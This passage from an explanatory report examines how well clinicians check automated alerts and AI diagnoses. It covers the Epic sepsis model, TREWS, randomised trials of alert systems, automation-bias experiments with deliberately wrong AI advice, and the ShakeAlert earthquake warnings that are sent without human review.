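| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Alerts per true case, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
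| Alerts per true case, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A score of 30 would be far above the Michigan threshold and just above Oregon's, but would raise no alert at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who moved from MetroHealth to the Michigan hospital and kept the same idea of a high score would be wrongly reassured by many patients' scores. The score only ranks patients within one hospital. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England, where a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The cut-off that best balanced misses against false alarms there was 9 for all visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

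MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Checking every alert is justified at a predictive value of 13% if missing a septic patient does about seven times as much harm as a needless check. That ratio is easier to accept when the check is a nurse's visit than when it means a course of strong antibiotics.

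Wong and colleagues' 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. Without one, the model cannot score a patient reliably in the first hour. These patients were 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Staff can infer almost nothing about whether a patient has sepsis from the lack of an alert in the first hour.

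Unlike its predecessor, version 2 does not seem to rely on a doctor suspecting sepsis first. Wong and colleagues dated a clinician's suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When they counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

### What counts as sepsis

Researchers decide whether a patient had sepsis by applying a rule to the medical record. Wong and colleagues used a rule known as Sepsis-3, which requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a measurable worsening of organ function. If a septic patient was never treated, the alert's failure to flag them therefore doesn't count as a miss. The rule can also make an alert that staff can see look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who responds with cultures and antibiotics fulfills two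 of the three criteria for sepsis.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch to version 2. Dutta and colleagues provide better reassurance. They ran version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing anyone the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89, so visible alerts cannot explain most of the model's accuracy. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they excluded all scores from after the first lactate order.

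The researchers also judged the same model by two other official definitions, one that Medicare uses to rate hospitals and one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. At balanced cut-offs, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, 6.8% by Medicare's and 5.9% by the surveillance definition. No threshold raised the share of flagged patients who had sepsis above 50%. How often a hospital's alerts are right therefore depends partly on which definition it uses.

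### Counting by hospital stay or by prediction

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital group around Boston. They used version 2 without local tuning, hid its scores from staff, and set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. In Wong and colleagues' study, that threshold would have flagged fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

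The model flagged patients of whom 14.5% had sepsis, but only about 4% of its individual alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.86 when results were counted by hospital stay and 0.62 when they were counted by individual prediction. Both analyses used the same model, patients and threshold.

The count by stay uses one score per patient. For a patient who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else it is the highest score in the whole stay. The count by prediction uses a new score for each patient every hour. This is the highest score from the previous two hours, and it is compared with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

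Suppose two patients' scores each remain above 25 for 24 hours, and then only the first patient develops sepsis. Counting by hospital stay gives one true alert and one false one, a predictive value of 50%. Counting by hour gives about 8 true alerts and 16 false ones for the first patient and 24 false ones for the second, a predictive value of about 17%.

Tuttle and colleagues consider the count by stay biased towards good results. Clinicians at the bedside cannot identify the eight hours before onset, because they don't yet know whether or when sepsis will begin. The method also discards earlier false alarms in patients who developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

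The count by prediction is a closer guide for a doctor interrupted by an alert, who wants to know whether this patient is about to become septic. A ward drawing up a list of patients to watch closely can use the count by stay. Wong and colleagues found the same gap at their four sites. Staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts per true case over the whole hospital stay, but 24 to 69 if sepsis had to begin within four hours.

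### Muting and alert fatigue

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, so that a score that stays high doesn't trigger a new one every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this is because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier, so muting affects them most. For example, a patient's score might cross the threshold at noon, and a nurse might examine the patient and correctly find no sign of sepsis. If the patient starts to deteriorate at five, the silence after the noon check still blocks any alert until eight. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score end the silence early,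 but neither group simulated this.

If every alert is left on, staff may ignore most of them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article, cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model's errors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that most medical alert systems either get responses to between 6% and 45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff. Staff who ignore an alert may still be treating the patient, as Copenhagen's dispatchers often were. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it does mean that nobody can rely on an alert to prompt a second look.

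### TREWS and the request for a verdict

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built another machine-learning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and installed it in five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. When TREWS flags a patient, it prompts the clinician to record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Henry and colleagues reported that over two years, TREWS raised alerts on 31,591 of 469,419 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

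The alerts were not unusually accurate. About a quarter concerned patients whom researchers later classed as septic, about the same share as for version 2 of Epic's model at Oregon and Emory. However, TREWS caught 82% of septic patients, while the Epic figures are for a threshold that caught 60%. The low number of alerts may have helped, as 31,591 over two years is about nine a day per hospital.

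Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the five hospitals about why they used TREWS. Few understood how the model worked, and they did not much mind. They cared more about whether they could confirm an alert by looking at the patient. After early feedback from staff, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that staff would have something to find at the bedside. The hospital's previous alert had followed a fixed rule, and one doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

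Waiting for a visible sign shortens the warning time that makes prediction attractive. Henry and colleagues argue that a clinician who gets an alert too early to verify will probably reject it and will trust the next one less.

Researchers can also use the verdicts to measure how accurate the human check was. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the roughly 7,600 alerts they evaluated for patients whom researchers later classed as septic, and they rejected about 75% of the other alerts they evaluated. Of all the evaluated alerts, 27% concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 51% of the alerts clinicians confirmed and about one in eight of those they rejected.

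Some of those dismissals were probably right at the time, because the patient became septic later. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the typical signs or was very ill in other ways, and when the alert came in the evening or at night. They were also slower to evaluate alerts after a day with many of them. The check was therefore weakest on unusual cases, where a doctor's own judgement is also most likely to fail.

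### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

The best-known result about TREWS comes from 6,877 septic patients whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* rightly warns that the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

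Staffing is one possible explanation. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an alert may wait longer when the care team is small or overwhelmed, and such a team may also give worse care in every other respect. Another is the clarity of the case. If clinicians confirm textbook sepsis quickly and hesitate over ambiguous cases, the late group contains more patients who were hard to diagnose and treat. The dismissal pattern suggests that this happened. The researchers adjusted for severity and presentation using the medical record, which seldom shows whether the doctor on duty was also handling other emergencies.

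A larger limitation is that all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no group without TREWS. Even if adjustment had removed every difference between the groups, the result would show only that prompt treatment saves lives, which doctors already had reason to believe. Clinicians might have recognised the obvious cases just as quickly without the software.

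### Randomised trials

Trials that assign the alert at random avoid this difficulty, and their results are mixed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. The gain in speed is modest, and given the estimate of one death per 250 patients for each hour of delay, only a very large trial could detect any effect on deaths.

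SCREEN, a large trial that Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, ran on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert used a simple rule, not machine learning, and appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure, altered mental state) within 12 hours. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the nurses and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. Every ward began with the alert hidden, and the researchers then made it visible on five wards at a time, in random order.

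Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital deaths were 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it. The alert was associated with a lower risk of death only after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and between periods. The adjusted risk was 15% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 23%. Some adjustment was clearly needed because the alert periods came later, when COVID-19 was more common, and patients in them were more than twice as likely to have it on admission.

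The adjusted benefit is also hard to reconcile with what staff did. It implies one life saved for every 206 patients screened, of whom about 30 would have triggered an alert, since about 15% of patients on the alert wards did. For every 30 such patients, staff who could see the alerts gave fluids within 12 hours to about two more than staff who could not, and gave new antibiotics during the stay to two or three more. Saving one life by treating so few extra patients would be a remarkably strong effect, unless the alerts also led staff to treat patients sooner or watch them more closely in ways not captured by these counts.

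Nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alert for more than 70% of the patients who triggered it, but only 14% of those patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alert was hidden. The compulsory acknowledgement recorded only that somebody had seen the alert, without showing whether they had checked it. The alert may also have caused harm, as more patients in the alert group started dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%) and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Nearly equal shares needed drugs to support their blood pressure (2.9% against 2.8%), although after adjustment the risk was 14% lower with the alert.

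*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Virginia trial of a display that clinicians could choose whether to use. On an 85-bed heart ward, screens showed how the predicted risk of deterioration was changing for patients in some beds but not others. Over 10,422 admissions, the researchers found no improvement in the combined rate of deaths, emergency transfers to intensive care and similar events. The result may understate the display's value, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds that had it, and sicker patients tended to move into those beds. The researchers dropped patients from the analysis when they moved, so the comparison group lost some of the people most likely to deteriorate.

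The clearest benefit in a randomised trial came from CONCERN, a system that looks for deterioration in general. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two health systems, and that 0.55% of patients died in hospital where staff had CONCERN's scores, compared with 0.95% where they did not. That is one death avoided for every 250 patients.

CONCERN relies largely on nurses' behaviour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that its hourly score reflects how often and when nurses assess a patient, since worried nurses check more often. The first Epic model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, which made it nearly useless to the doctors who already had them. CONCERN passes nurses' suspicions to colleagues who may not share them yet. This works only while nurses keep deciding for themselves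 whom to worry about, because if they waited for the score before checking on a patient, the score would lose the information it depends on.

No comparable trial supports the Epic Sepsis Model. Dutta and colleagues found a single study reporting better outcomes with it, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. They doubt the figure because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital campaigning against sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. More recent figures are available for another Epic product, a general deterioration score. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% when the score alerted rapid response teams, whose job is to go to the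 bedside. Other changes in care over the same period may also have contributed to the fall. But alerting people who have time to examine the patient at least removes one reason sepsis alerts go unanswered.

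## Experiments in which physicians check AI diagnoses

Studies of live sepsis alerts can rarely show whether a clinician was right to dismiss an alert. Researchers therefore give doctors written cases or stored images with known diagnoses, along with AI diagnoses, some of them deliberately wrong. The doctors caught some of the wrong diagnoses but accepted many others. When the AI was more accurate than the doctors, letting them overrule it often made the final diagnoses worse than the AI's own.

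### Biased predictions and their explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They did two cases without AI and six with a model's prediction. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation in the form of an overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

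Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw overlays explaining a biased AI's predictions were only about two percentage points more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The overlays should have revealed the bias. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and bone density has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia. But an overlay shows only where the model found its signal, not what it inferred, so the clinician has to notice that the area is irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction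 is worthless.

Explanations have done little in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a language model removed much of its benefit to less experienced doctors, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

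Whether AI predictions help on average therefore depends on how often they are wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased prediction without an explanation lowered physicians' accuracy about four times as much as a sound one raised it. At that ratio, predictions would lower average accuracy if more than about one in five were biased.

### Faulty advice and trained doctors

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had no special preparation for judging AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got sound recommendations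 for every case. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the first choice was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was faulty. The trial had no group working without AI, so its results can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

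*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

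One possible reason for the difference is that a category on a mammogram scale is harder to refute than a named disease. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify independently. A doctor who doubts a written diagnosis can compare it with the symptoms and laboratory results, while a radiologist who doubts a category can only look at the same image again.

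All three experiments contained far more AI errors than a good system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The displayed diagnosis was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without AI were right with it. In 32, pathologists who had been right without AI were wrong with it, and in 12 of those they had adopted the AI's error. Those 12 are 10% of the AI's errors, but pathologists probably went along with more, because the count leaves out cases they would have got wrong anyway.

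So the experiments with planted errors exaggerate the total harm a good system would do through automation bias. They may also understate how readily doctors would accept any one of its errors. A pathologist who sees a wrong suggestion once in 44 readings gets little practice at spotting one and has good reason to expect the next suggestion to be right.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

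One remedy is to give doctors evidence they can check themselves. Similarly, one criterion in US rules on clinical software is whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering and cites what it finds. They tested it on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

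The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the doctors' errors overlapped with CORA's.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Doctor right in the end | 577 | 31 | 608 |

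CORA by itself was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors' accuracy rose by nearly 12 points with its help but remained 5 points below CORA's own. Yet the doctors had knowledge that CORA lacked, since their first answer was right in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. They would have reached 94% if they had switched answers in exactly the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. They switched in 110 of those 171 cases, and they kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

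The citations strongly affected which answers doctors kept. When CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support it, doctors with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The doctors also judged the support themselves, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read the source more generously.

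Still, it was reasonable to trust a supported answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. But CORA chose the sources. Although a guideline is evidence from outside the system, a system with a wrong answer will tend to retrieve passages that fit that answer. A doctor who wants an independent check has to look for a source that CORA did not choose.

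### Combinations that do worse than the AI alone

CORA's doctors fit a pattern that *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found across many fields. The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

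The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone. This is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors AI, but it is less relevant to whether a doctor should approve the output of an AI that is already better than the doctor.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When sorting images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People and AI together also did better at creating content than at making decisions, and diagnosis is a decision task.

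A little arithmetic shows how hard it is for a checker to improve on a good system. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the checker puts right, and *s* the share of its right answers that the checker spoils. The accuracy of the two together is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only when:

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The ratio of right to wrong answers from CORA was 644 to 92, or 7. To avoid lowering accuracy, doctors had to be at least seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. They ended up right on 34% of CORA's wrong answers and wrong on 10% of its right ones, a ratio of about three. For a system that is 98% accurate, the checker would need a ratio of 49. The checker must be very good at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers, but doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI.

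In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The doctors hardly benefited from GPT-4, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers hardly benefited from correct alerts. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which doctors did gain from AI, though in neither trial did they clearly outperform the AI alone.

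### The case against a weaker checker

These results suggest that some patients would be better off without the human check, and the argument for this has grown stronger as the systems have improved. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model, mainly GPT-5, to play a panel of doctors. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for general physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, it was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%.

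Suppose a doctor from that study had to approve every diagnosis. If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the system's, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in 53% of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true in 6%. Overruling the system at every disagreement would replace a right answer with a wrong one nearly nine times as often as the opposite, while never overruling it would only add delay. The check therefore helps only if doctors can recognize the 6% of cases in which they are right and the system is wrong, and the experiments with planted errors give little reason to think they can. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, concedes that the model assumes consistent human reviewers, which "does not always hold true".

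AI also outperformed doctors on real emergency cases. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, summarised by the medical reference service Epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues gave the records of 76 emergency cases to OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors. At triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors. Its lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available.

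### What the doctor can still add

The MAI-DxO figures come from a simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of it. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then types questions and orders tests to learn more. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers only what it is asked. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes one up that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers and found eight that were potentially problematic and none that gave the diagnosis away.

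Unlike the Gatekeeper, a sick person may misunderstand a question, forget to mention a medicine, or look worse than their blood results suggest. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the emergency cases use the same kind of simulated exchange and leave out patients who went straight to intensive care. In a real emergency department, someone has to collect this information from the patient. A doctor who examines the patient before approving a diagnosis adds evidence that neither MAI-DxO nor a doctor at a keyboard had.

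Nori and colleagues point out that their hard simulated cases include no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so they could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. The emergency cases came from patients a hospital had already decided to admit. This is a serious gap for crisis diagnosis, where most cases are not emergencies.

The doctors in the comparison were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone. Inc. Russia observes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. In the 2025 version, the doctors could not look anything up and averaged 20%. In the 2026 study, doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, so their accuracy depends a good deal on their working conditions. Specialists would presumably do better still, but nobody has measured whether they would beat the system.

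Even a much weaker diagnostician can check a diagnosis if there is a test for it. In one of Nori and colleagues' cases, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed hand sanitizer, and he had. Many doctors would not have thought to ask this, but any of them could have asked it and ordered the blood test that confirmed the answer.

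The value of the check therefore depends on whether the doctor brings new evidence. Such evidence helps even when the doctor would have scored 36% alone. The system could suggest a suitable test, and one of MAI-DxO's simulated doctors, Dr. Challenger, is already assigned to propose tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

A weaker checker might also help by making different errors from the AI. CORA's doctors were right in about half the cases that CORA got wrong, but their errors may overlap much more in the most difficult cases. Nobody has published how often doctors were right in the cases that MAI-DxO got wrong, and Brodeur and colleagues' study doesn't report this for o1. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objects that the study also doesn't analyze whether o1's errors are concentrated among older patients, people who do not speak English or people with unusual symptoms.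 Without that information, a hospital can't tell a checker which cases need the closest review.

### What improves checking

Doctors are usually advised to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, to counter anchoring. The evidence for this advice is weaker than its popularity suggests. The doctors who used CORA all committed to an answer first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, so the order is not decisive. Recording a first opinion at least makes disagreement visible, which can prompt a further test.

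Doctors also have to keep their opinion from the AI, because a chatbot that knows what the doctor suspects may just agree. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this kind of influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. The first Epic sepsis model had the same defect because it counted a doctor's antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis.

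Telling doctors how much to trust each answer has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which averaged scores from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

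Other models can probably spot planted errors easily, because they had no tendency to make those errors themselves. Several models may share a real error, and then the light would be green despite it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) deals with this danger by having medical language models abstain on uncertain cases.

Abstaining leads to selective referral, in which only the uncertain cases go to a doctor, as with the disaster-message tool AIDR. The CORA study, in which three doctors rated the sources for each of 192 questions, allows a rough test of this. If CORA had referred only the 38 questions on which most raters found no supporting source, doctors would have seen 13 of its 24 errors. The other 11, which had convincing citations, would have gone unchecked. CORA also couldn't have sorted the questions alone, because someone had to read the sources first.

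Medical experience somewhat protects doctors from accepting wrong AI advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong. A course in AI is evidently not enough protection, since all the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken one and still accepted wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped. Time should matter too, but none of these experiments varied it. Qazi and colleagues' doctors accepted wrong advice even with an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a dispatcher has.

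### Loss of skill

All these measures assume that the doctor can still make the diagnosis without help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed over the same period, so the study does not prove that AI caused the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

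Emergencies make this loss of skill worse because each kind is rare. A doctor may see a particular poisoning once in a career, and if an AI system usually diagnoses it first, the doctor never practises doing so. Selective referral also removes the routine cases that teach doctors what an ordinary patient looks like. Doctors can keep the skill by diagnosing some patients without AI, but those patients lose any benefit it would have given them. Practising on simulated cases avoids this. The doctors in Nori and colleagues' study took about 12 minutes over each case, so a hospital could set a few every month and see which of its doctors could still catch a wrong diagnosis.

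## Earthquake warnings sent without a human check

The doctors in those experiments had minutes to check an AI diagnosis, but people near an earthquake have seconds to take cover, so a warning that needed human approval would usually arrive too late. ShakeAlert, the warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, therefore sends its alerts without a human check. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and state agencies. Nearly all its alerts have been for real earthquakes, but in December 2025 it sent phones across northern California a warning of an earthquake that had not happened.

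ShakeAlert detects an earthquake that has already begun and warns places the strong shaking hasn't reached yet. An earthquake sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 km a second and do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 km a second and do much more. Sensors near the source pick up the P-waves, and the system sends an electronic warning that travels faster than the S-waves.

### How an alert reaches a phone

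Nearly 1,700 seismic stations in the three states, and some in neighbouring states such as Nevada, send data to the system (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). The USGS's *ShakeAlert System Algorithms* describes an algorithm called EPIC, which looks for P-waves and declares an earthquake once at least four stations, and 40% of those nearby, have detected them. EPIC estimates the magnitude from how far the ground has moved at each station, using between half a second and about four seconds of data.

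A second algorithm, FinDer, needs at least four neighbouring stations to record an acceleration above 2 cm/s². It compares the pattern of shaking with stored templates, and the closest match gives the magnitude and the rupture's length and direction. A third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has shifted, but contributes only to estimates of magnitude 7 or more.

Another program merges the estimates into a weighted average, which relies mostly on EPIC below magnitude 5.5 and on FinDer above 6.0. The system then predicts how strongly each area will shake and publishes a message if the result passes set thresholds. The algorithms recognize patterns in sensor readings and are not language models.

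Where stations are dense, ShakeAlert sends its first message four to six seconds after an earthquake starts, according to McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) in *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*. The government sends Wireless Emergency Alerts to phones when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, in areas where the system expects at least light shaking. The MyShake app sends alerts from magnitude 4.5 and also covers areas where weak shaking is expected. Licensed operators also connect the messages to machines, for example to slow trains. Other uses include shutting valves and opening fire-station doors, which could otherwise jam, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

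The table shows how much warning a phone owner would get in a shallow earthquake if the first message went out after five seconds and took two more to arrive.

| Distance from epicentre | S-waves arrive after | Warning with no check | Warning with a 10-second check | Warning with a 20-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 7 s | 0 s | none | none |
| 50 km | 14 s | 7 s | none | none |
| 100 km | 29 s | 22 s | 12 s | 2 s |

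McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. Copenhagen's dispatchers took about 20 seconds after a visible alert to recognise a cardiac arrest. If a seismologist took that long to check an earthquake warning, people 100 km away would have two seconds left to act, and people closer would have less or none.

Even without a human check, a warning can come too late. McGuire and colleagues report that in the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, places with the most violent shaking had between 0 and 12 seconds of warning. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* found that the government's wireless alerts often did not arrive before the shaking started.

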